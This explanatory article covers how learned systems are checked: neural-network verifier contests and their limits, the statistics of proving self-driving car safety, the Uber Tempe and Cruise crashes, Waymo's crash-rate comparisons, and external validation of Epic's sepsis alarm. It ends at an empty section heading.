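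Verifiers are software and have bugs. The 2025 contest included 50 queries with hidden counterexamples, so the correct verdict was always "fails". The winner, whose developers had proposed this test, found all 50. Two other tools wrongly declared that the property held, in 12 and 18 cases respectively. When a tool reports a failure, it can output the input that caused it, which anyone can test, but the contest doesn't yet require comparable evidence when a tool reports success. Ladner and colleagues describe checkable proofs of success as a longer-term goal. Until tools provide them, a certifier who accepts a verified network must also trust the verifier.

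### Rounding

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round their results. Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 for x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic y = x, so a verifier could prove that y is at least 0.5 whenever x is. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers near 100 million are eight apart, so x + 100,000,000 rounds to 100,000,000 and y is always 0. Few real networks contain such extreme numbers, but small rounding errors can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores.

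The verifier may also introduce rounding errors. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed and rebuilt its equations whenever the accumulated error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the result but does not guarantee that it is correct.

In 2025 the contest organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine and not on another. The rule for accepting these counterexamples could change the ranking. On one set of image queries, the tool NNV came first when the organisers required an exact violation on their own machine. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, it came last, with 19 verdicts counted as wrong. The stricter procedure of 2026 makes such checks repeatable on one fixed set-up, but Ladner and colleagues accept that it can't settle borderline cases for every implementation. One remedy is to account for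 rounding in the proof, as the French tool PyRAT does for calculations on ordinary processors, and another is to prove that the property holds with a margin.

### When the inputs are images or sentences

The ACAS Xu properties depend on inputs that are physical quantities. An engineer can mark off "close and head-on" with a few inequalities, but can't do the same for "contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. Vision researchers therefore usually check local robustness. A network is δ-robust at an image x if it gives the same label to every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than δ:

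max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ ⇒ label(x′) = label(x)

A network could pass this test while mislabelling both images, and the proof covers only images close to one chosen photograph. The test is still hard to pass. In 2025 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of 45 robustness queries about networks that classify traffic signs, and no tool proved any of the 45. Two of the three networks were more than 95 per cent accurate on ordinary German test images.

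A network that generates images can partly make up for the missing specification. One contest problem concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Earlier research had placed a second network in front of it, which generates the image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so an engineer can write properties about positions on the taxiway. Six tools settled all 60 queries in 2025, and 59 properties held. But the proofs apply only to images the generator can produce. If it never learned to produce images of wet tarmac at sunset, the proofs don't cover taxiing in those conditions.

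Text raises the same difficulty. Another contest problem uses small networks to recognise, for instance, when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks the smallest box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. In 2025, 433 of 1,080 such boxes passed when checked with α,β-CROWN. Some points in a box may match no sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

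### Certifying learned components for aircraft

Aviation regulators have begun to examine these methods. In 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for "learning assurance", EASA's term for evidence that developers managed the data and training of a learned component properly. Collins has also given the verification contest a realistic test case, three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The properties to be checked require the estimate to stay stable when sensor readings change slightly, to move in the right direction as readings shift, or to stay in a given range under given conditions. Six tools settled all 62 queries in 2025. The property failed in 23 of them, which suggests that ordinary training can leave many such faults uncorrected.

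The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began working together in 2019 on a standard for developing and certifying learned components in aviation. Such a standard can require engineers to justify their data, requirements and tests, even for components that no verifier can handle. A proof gives much firmer knowledge, but only about a few properties.

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues wrote in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could check. They added that most existing standards contained little about autonomy or uncertainty. A year later, Winter and colleagues limited their certification scheme to low-risk applications of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. Contest organisers have since improved the language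 for writing properties, and the 2026 version can express relations between several networks, but somebody still has to decide which properties an aircraft needs.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to much more capable systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose three parts: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

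By this standard, the original ACAS Xu work had a verifier and some specifications but no world model, so it couldn't show that the aircraft wouldn't collide. Later work has begun to supply a world model for simple machines. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 80 queries about whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable, and 68 of the properties held. A small network trained to approximate the physics represented the drone's motion, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is.

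Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols but not about the physical world. He doubts that anyone can model or measure something as complicated as a human body precisely enough for a proof to rule out the harms people fear most.

A defender can answer that a world model doesn't have to be precise if it is cautious. For example, it could allow for every gust of wind up to a certain strength without predicting any of them. The system could also watch for conditions outside the model and hand over to a simpler controller when they occur. This answer is convincing for two aircraft, whose movements obey well-understood limits. It is much weaker for a system that talks to people, because a model that allowed for every possible reaction would probably rule out nearly everything useful the system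 could do. Relying on a handover also makes the guarantee depend on someone or something noticing when conditions fall outside the model.

AI may make verifiers easier to build. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, came second in the 2026 contest. It scored 2,278.6 points against the winner's 2,344.0 and gave no answers that the organisers marked as incorrect. AI systems also wrote formal mathematical proofs in 2026 that computers could check step by step. Such proofs reduce the need to trust whoever or whatever wrote them, so this progress makes assurance easier to obtain for properties that people can state.

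It helps less with the specification. In mathematics the statement to prove is usually fixed before the work starts, and the contest organisers likewise gave Vibecheck its properties. An AI system could suggest properties for a new aircraft network, perhaps including some engineers had missed. Engineers would still have to judge whether those properties were the right ones, as they did when 35 ACAS Xu networks failed property 2 and they decided the networks were acceptable.

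## Self-driving cars: what testing can show and what crash records add

Proofs like those for the small aircraft networks don't extend to a car's camera images, so developers of self-driving cars rely mostly on simulation, test tracks and driving on public roads. Road testing can support a statistical guarantee, but deaths per mile are so rare that this takes an enormous amount of driving. Companies have therefore put cars on the road before anyone could know their death rate, and much of the evidence about the cars' safety has come from crash records.

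### How far a clean record goes

Suppose that a car has probability p of a fatal failure on each mile, independently of every other mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below p needs enough miles that a car with rate p would have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and n ≈ 3/p

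The 95 per cent means that a car with a rate of p or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a car that has passed is safe, because that also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The required distance is 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula would become 4.74.

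All this driving would show only that the car is no worse than the average human driver. Measuring its death rate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, would require driving until about 96 deaths had occurred, because the relative uncertainty of a count shrinks with the square root of the count (1.96/√96 = 0.2). At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

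Injuries are easier to study because they happen more often. RAND, the research institute that published the report, put the 2015 rate at 78 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3/p is less than four million miles. But a good injury record is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car could avoid almost all minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills.

### Butler and Finelli on ultra-reliable software

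Aircraft engineers had already faced a harder version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. To show this by the 3/p rule, a single test computer would have to run without failing for three billion hours, or 342,000 years. Ten thousand computers running at once would need 34 years.

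Separate teams can write two versions of the program, so that the aircraft is in danger only if both fail together. Butler and Finelli argued that this doesn't avoid the testing problem, because nobody can show that the failures are independent enough without testing on the same impossible scale. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, which is well within the target. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. If just one failure in a thousand affects both versions, the pair fails once in 100 million hours, ten times too often.

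Self-driving cars have a less demanding target. At 25 miles an hour, there is about one death per 3.7 million hours of human driving, so a large fleet can eventually drive enough to show how it compares, though many members of the public will have shared the road with it by then.

### Updates and new cities

The n in the formula counts miles driven by one system in one mix of conditions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 170.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of 2025. Waymo gives a total of 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, so it drove nearly 17 million miles a month in the first half of that year. If the company released new driving software every month, a month without a death would show only that the version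 in use causes fewer than about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about sixteen times the human rate.

Most updates change little, so there is no good reason to discard all the earlier evidence each time. An engineer can argue that the new version differs from the old one only in how it treats, for example, double-parked lorries, and test that behaviour separately. Confidence in the new version then depends on the engineer's argument as well as on the miles driven. The argument is weaker when the update retrains a learned component, because training can change the outputs for scenes the engineer did not mean to affect.

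Moving a fleet to a new city is a form of drift, because the cars may face unfamiliar conditions. Waymo says its current cities get no appreciable snow, so its crash rates can't show how its cars handle snow. Insurers have to price a fleet that makes such a move, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* treats this as a problem in credibility theory, the actuarial method of giving a short record less weight and wider experience more.

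### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The best-documented death in the testing of self-driving cars happened in Tempe, Arizona, shortly before ten in the evening. A Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The road was dry and had street lighting.

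The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the system's logs. The sequence below follows its *Vehicle Automation Report* and final report. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
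| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
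| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path; steering plan no longer works; system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; system sounds an alert and begins to slow the SUV gently |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The sensors had detected Herzberg from more than 100 metres away. The system failed to predict her path because it relied on an object's earlier positions but discarded them whenever the object's classification changed. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a new object that had not yet moved. It never classified her as a pedestrian. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for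 jaywalking pedestrians".

Uber's engineers had added the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could step in. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe.

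When the suppression began, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes take to reach full force, immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the speed at impact from 39 to about 17 miles an hour, which Herzberg might have survived. On the same assumptions, braking from a second before the suppression began would have stopped the SUV before it reached her.

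Uber had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, to keep the two from interfering. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of the encounter for the investigators. With Volvo's system active, the car avoided the collision in seventeen and hit the pedestrian at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The operator was the remaining safeguard. A cabin camera showed her looking down for most of the last six seconds before impact and looking up about one second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Tempe police concluded that she had been watching a television programme on her phone.

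### What the recordings settled

The logs established when the sensors detected Herzberg, how the system classified her, what it predicted and when it withheld braking, but investigators needed time and help from Uber's engineers to read them. According to the preliminary report, which Fortune (2018) described that May, the system first classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. The final account, a year and a half later, replaced this simple sequence with the repeated changes of classification shown above.

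They also showed that the black box was only part of the problem. Unsteady classification is a familiar weakness of learned perception, but people chose to discard an object's history, wait a second before braking, leave out jaywalkers and disconnect Volvo's brakes. A reviewer could have questioned these choices before the car left the depot without understanding a neural network, for example by asking what the car would do if someone crossed away from a crosswalk.

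The data could not show whether one operator was enough, or how carefully Uber should have supervised her. The NTSB used interviews and company documents for that, and its *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* covers some of them. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one a few months before the crash. It had cameras that could reveal an inattentive operator, but managers seldom reviewed the footage. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

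The NTSB found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Uber contributed through weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a failure to guard against the complacency that automation can cause. The board attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". CollisionWeek used that phrase in its headline, *NTSB Says ‘Inadequate Safety Culture’ Contributed to Uber Automated Test Vehicle Crash* (2019). The other contributing factors were Herzberg's impairment by drugs, her crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lack of oversight.

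Someone else could accept every timestamp and still rank these causes differently. Uber had designed a system that depended on a person staying alert through hours of nothing happening, which people are known to do badly. Prosecutors nevertheless found no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The logs showed the order of events, but the board and the prosecutors assigned blame based on what they thought each party owed to other people on the road.

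The NTSB called on federal regulators to review companies' safety plans before allowing automated test vehicles on public roads.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's cars have since driven enough miles without a human driver to allow meaningful comparisons with human driving. The most useful independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It compares 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways.

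The main obstacle was that robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report a scraped bumper. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept 736 crashes on public roads from 977 incidents across all companies, and judged that 159 were, or might be, worth reporting. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the 159, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

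Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles to June 2026. It uses local police data, adjusted to match the parts of each city where the company's cars drive most. The ranges for Waymo's figures below reflect uncertainty in its crash counts but not in the human rate.

| Analysis | Outcome | Difference from human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | All reportable crashes | −68% | −75% to −60% |
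| Teoh and colleagues | Non-fatal injury crashes | −81% | −89% to −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Hitting the car in front | −91% | −98% to −63% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Hit from behind | −40% | −65% to +3% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes with cyclists | +19% | −62% to +269% |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | −82% | −85% to −79% |
| Waymo | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | −82% | −85% to −77% |
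| Waymo | Serious injury or death | −95% | −99% to −85% |

The cyclist result comes from just three crashes, too few to show much about whether Waymo does better or worse than human drivers. Over more miles, Waymo reports nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its human benchmark. Data from the first months in a new city can also be inconclusive. In the IIHS data, Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles in Austin, slightly above the human rate, but the true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

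### How well the comparison holds up

Waymo raises the police figure in its injury benchmark to account for unreported crashes, using federal researchers' estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. This correction may be wrong for particular cities, but without it the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower.

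Waymo's injury figures also look better because some of its cars are empty, so nobody inside can get hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no occupants. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy in them too and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study's benchmarks included a stricter one, recent cars with modern driver-assistance features. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than those cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not independent.

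The IIHS study is only partly independent of Waymo. Two of its three researchers had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo employees, and its mileage figures come from Waymo. However, the researchers interpreted the crash reports themselves and counted doubtful cases against the company. The different methods all show a large reduction in injuries, which is hard to explain by one biased choice.

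Waymo also pools crash data from all its software versions. Recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast, but a version that drove badly for a few weeks might not noticeably change the average. Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. In late 2025 the school district in Austin reported that its own bus cameras had filmed Waymo cars illegally passing a stopped school bus about twenty times. Some of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem, and the company issued a recall that December.

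None of these results carries over to other companies. IIHS president David Harkey limited the finding to "these driverless cars" and "a limited scale" in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal reports on driverless crashes. It compares the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage data. If junction crashes fall by 90 per cent while all crashes fall by 70 per cent, junction crashes shrink to a third of their former share. But their share would also shrink if junction crashes stayed constant and every other type became more common, so the method can't show whether a company's cars are safer overall.

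### What the miles say about deaths

In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) rejects the confident claims of the industry's supporters and argues that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The headline is fair about deaths but too sceptical about injuries in Waymo's case.

No Waymo car was in a fatal crash during the 50 million miles of the IIHS study. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national death rate used earlier, partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash.) At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a 33 per cent chance, e^(−1.1), of having none.

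Waymo cars were later involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo car, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider. At the human rate, a fleet driving 271.3 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes. If these two were Waymo's only ones, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 6 per cent chance of doing as well. That would be encouraging, but it falls just short of the usual standard of proof. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to report on deaths separately.

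Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar estimate in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. He calculated that Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it matched a human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which would take more than twenty years at that pace. The fleet has since grown so much that it covered a third of that distance in the first half of 2026. Time is now less of an obstacle than keeping the software and service area constant long enough for the total mileage to be meaningful.

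Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids common human mistakes such as speeding. But the simulations can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, such as losing its record of a pedestrian's movement every half-second.

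### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Monitoring depends on companies disclosing what they know. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about twenty feet.

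Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning because the car had recorded it. But Cruise left it out of its written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Employees played video of the crash in meetings with officials, in some cases over a poor connection, and did not point out what happened after the first stop. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

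A law firm that General Motors and Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that employees intended to deceive them. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and later that year it admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

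In Tempe, investigators could see that the system had misjudged a pedestrian, and they could ask why. In the San Francisco crash, the recorder worked properly, but regulators had an incomplete report, so for the first days they had no reason to ask about the pull-over manoeuvre. Cruise's other cars kept running the same software during that time.

### Rules on reporting and recorders

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies since 2021 to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged within thirty seconds of impact. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days to report serious crashes. It also removed many trivial incidents by setting a minimum level of property damage for minor crashes, close to the threshold for ordinary police reports. Other defects in the data slowed the IIHS researchers. The 1,692 records described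 only 977 incidents, nearly all the narratives contained redactions, and some companies had blacked out the whole text.

Most new American cars have an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking when it detects a crash. These data come from the crash itself, whereas a crash report is a company's account of it. Federal rules don't require carmakers to fit a recorder, but they specify what it must store if they do. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to extend the period that recorders must cover before a crash from five seconds, sampled twice a second, to twenty seconds, sampled ten times a second. Under the rule as adopted, carmakers must comply from September 2027.

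Such a recorder would have been little help in Tempe. It can show that a car didn't brake, but not how the software classified the obstacle. Hitting a pedestrian may also change a heavy car's speed too little to trigger it. For autonomous vehicles, California law requires a separate mechanism that stores the automated system's sensor data from at least the thirty seconds before a collision, in a form that nobody can alter. The data must be kept for three years.

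UN Regulation 160 sets requirements for event data recorders in cars. Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires a second device that logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use it to tell whether the person or the system was driving, though it doesn't record what the system detected. (Engineers have proposed similar recorders for robots.) These regulations bind only the countries that apply them, which don't include the United States. The UN forum responsible has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, which combines a safety case before approval with monitoring and reporting afterwards.

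American rules still don't require companies to report how far their self-driving cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, while its competitors release little or none, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports for each location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately.

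## A hospital sepsis alarm checked after deployment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Checking a sepsis alarm is harder than judging self-driving cars by their crash records, partly because people mostly agree on what a crash is, while doctors use several definitions of sepsis and often can't tell at the time whether a patient has it. One of the most closely studied alarms is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted with almost no independent evidence of how well it worked.

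### The score and its spread

Epic Systems sells electronic health records, and by 2021 some 56 per cent of American hospitals and health systems used them. It built its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, and released it in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a learned component but a much simpler one than a neural network. The software calculates a single weighted total, s, of facts about the patient, such as an order for antibiotics, and converts it into a risk between 0 and 1:

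risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A total of 0 gives a risk of 0.5, and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. Staff see a score from 0 to 100, which the software recalculates every 15 or 20 minutes. They get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

Critics described the model's workings as a company secret. Epic disputed this in a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, saying that administrators at its customers could see the full formula, the inputs and accuracy figures. Patients and outside researchers still had no such access. But a hospital could not have worked out from the formula alone how often the alerts would be right, because that also depends on its patients.

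Epic didn't charge for the model, and hospitals that already used its health records system could switch it on. Epic's "honor roll" programme, which began in 2017, also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms and making other technical upgrades, according to a STAT investigation summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic answered that the programme was voluntary and required some sepsis prediction model, not necessarily its own. By June 2021, 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using Epic's model.

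### The Michigan study

That month Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation, in the journal *JAMA Internal Medicine*. External validation means testing a model on patients from somewhere other than the places that supplied its training data. The Michigan team looked back at 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis either by federal surveillance criteria or by diagnostic codes combined with signs of inflammation and organ failure. Then they checked whether the score had reached 6, the hospital's alert threshold, before the patient met the definition. Mind Matters (2021) gives the counts behind the results:

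| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that triggered an alert, was 843/2,552, or 33 per cent. Specificity, the share of other patients who triggered none, was 29,775/35,903, or 83 per cent. A nurse who receives an alert needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the chance that the patient really has or will develop sepsis. It also depends on the prevalence, the share of all patients who get sepsis, here about 7 per cent:

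(0.07 × 0.33) / (0.07 × 0.33 + 0.93 × 0.17) = 0.0231 / 0.1812 ≈ 0.127

The exact counts give 843/6,971, or 12.1 per cent. The small difference comes mainly from rounding the prevalence up from 6.6 per cent. Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they reassessed patients every time the score exceeded the threshold, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have to assess 109 to find one case.

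The negative predictive value, the chance that a patient without an alert was free of sepsis, was 95 per cent. Assuming that nobody had sepsis would have been right almost as often, because 93 per cent of all the patients were free of it.

Doctors often acted without the alarm. Of the 1,709 patients it missed, 60 per cent still received antibiotics in time. The alarm flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics, the group it might have helped most. Finding them took 6,971 alerts, or 38 for each of these patients.

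### Two numbers for the same model

Epic's documents reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team measured 0.63. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. For example, if two patients with sepsis score 3 and 9, and three without it score 1, 4 and 8, the patient with sepsis scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and scores that ranked every patient with sepsis above every patient without it would give 1.

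An AUC of 0.63 does not mean that the model classifies 63 per cent of patients correctly. AUC also does not account for how common sepsis is, so a model can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alarms.

Much of the gap between the two figures came from definitions. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objects that billing practices vary, that clinicians miss sepsis, and that Epic had in effect trained the model to recognise cases when clinicians recognised them. He adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. This is the specification problem again, since the two sides measured different things. Michigan's figure matters more to a hospital that wants an alert before its doctors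 notice sepsis.

Epic's spokesperson replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had not accounted for the tuning that should come before use. The threshold is a weak defence, because Michigan's was within the range Epic recommended. A higher one would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cases, and it wouldn't change the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Tuning is a better defence, since refitting the weights to local patients can raise the AUC, and some hospitals did report benefits after refining the model for at least a year. But if the model needs that tuning to perform well, Epic's published figures were a poor guide for hospitals that used it without tuning.

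In June 2021 Epic also cited a 4 per cent reduction in sepsis mortality at Prisma Health in South Carolina, and in July it cited reductions of 22 per cent there and 7 per cent at Yale. (The two Prisma figures may describe the same change, first in percentage points and then as a proportion.) Saving lives matters more than a high AUC, but hospitals that introduce an alarm often retrain staff and reorganise treatment at the same time, and a simple comparison of death rates before and after cannot separate the alarm's effect from the effects of those changes.

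Later studies mostly supported the Michigan result but showed how much it varied. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported a sensitivity of 14.7 per cent in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. A review by researchers at Northwell Health, described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, pooled external studies published up to August 2025 and found an average AUC of 0.65. Epic responded that most of those studies concerned its first-generation models.

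### An alarm that follows the doctor

Even 0.63 may overstate how much the model added to what doctors already knew, because of a problem researchers call label leakage. A doctor who suspects an infection may order a blood culture and antibiotics. The orders enter the patient's record and raise the score, which sets off the alarm. If the patient meets the definition of sepsis an hour later, a check done afterwards counts the alert as an early warning, even though the doctor suspected an infection before the alarm went off.

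Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, of which 4.9 per cent involved sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the late scores. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs that clinicians had begun to act. In 85 per cent of cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

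| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of clinical action | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient had a 5 per cent chance of sepsis, about the same as any other patient in the study, so the alert gave almost no information about a patient's risk.

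Two things may make the model look worse here than it was. Early scores rest on fewer measurements, so they would be somewhat less accurate even without leakage. Doctors also order fluids and lactate tests for reasons other than sepsis, so the first order doesn't always show that they suspected it. Even so, accuracy fell most when Kamran and colleagues cut off the scores at the blood culture, the order most closely tied to suspected infection, and hardly at all when they cut them off at fluids, which is the pattern leakage would produce. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic responded that other organisations had published evidence of the model's benefits in clinical settings with different workflows.

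### How an alarm changes its own record

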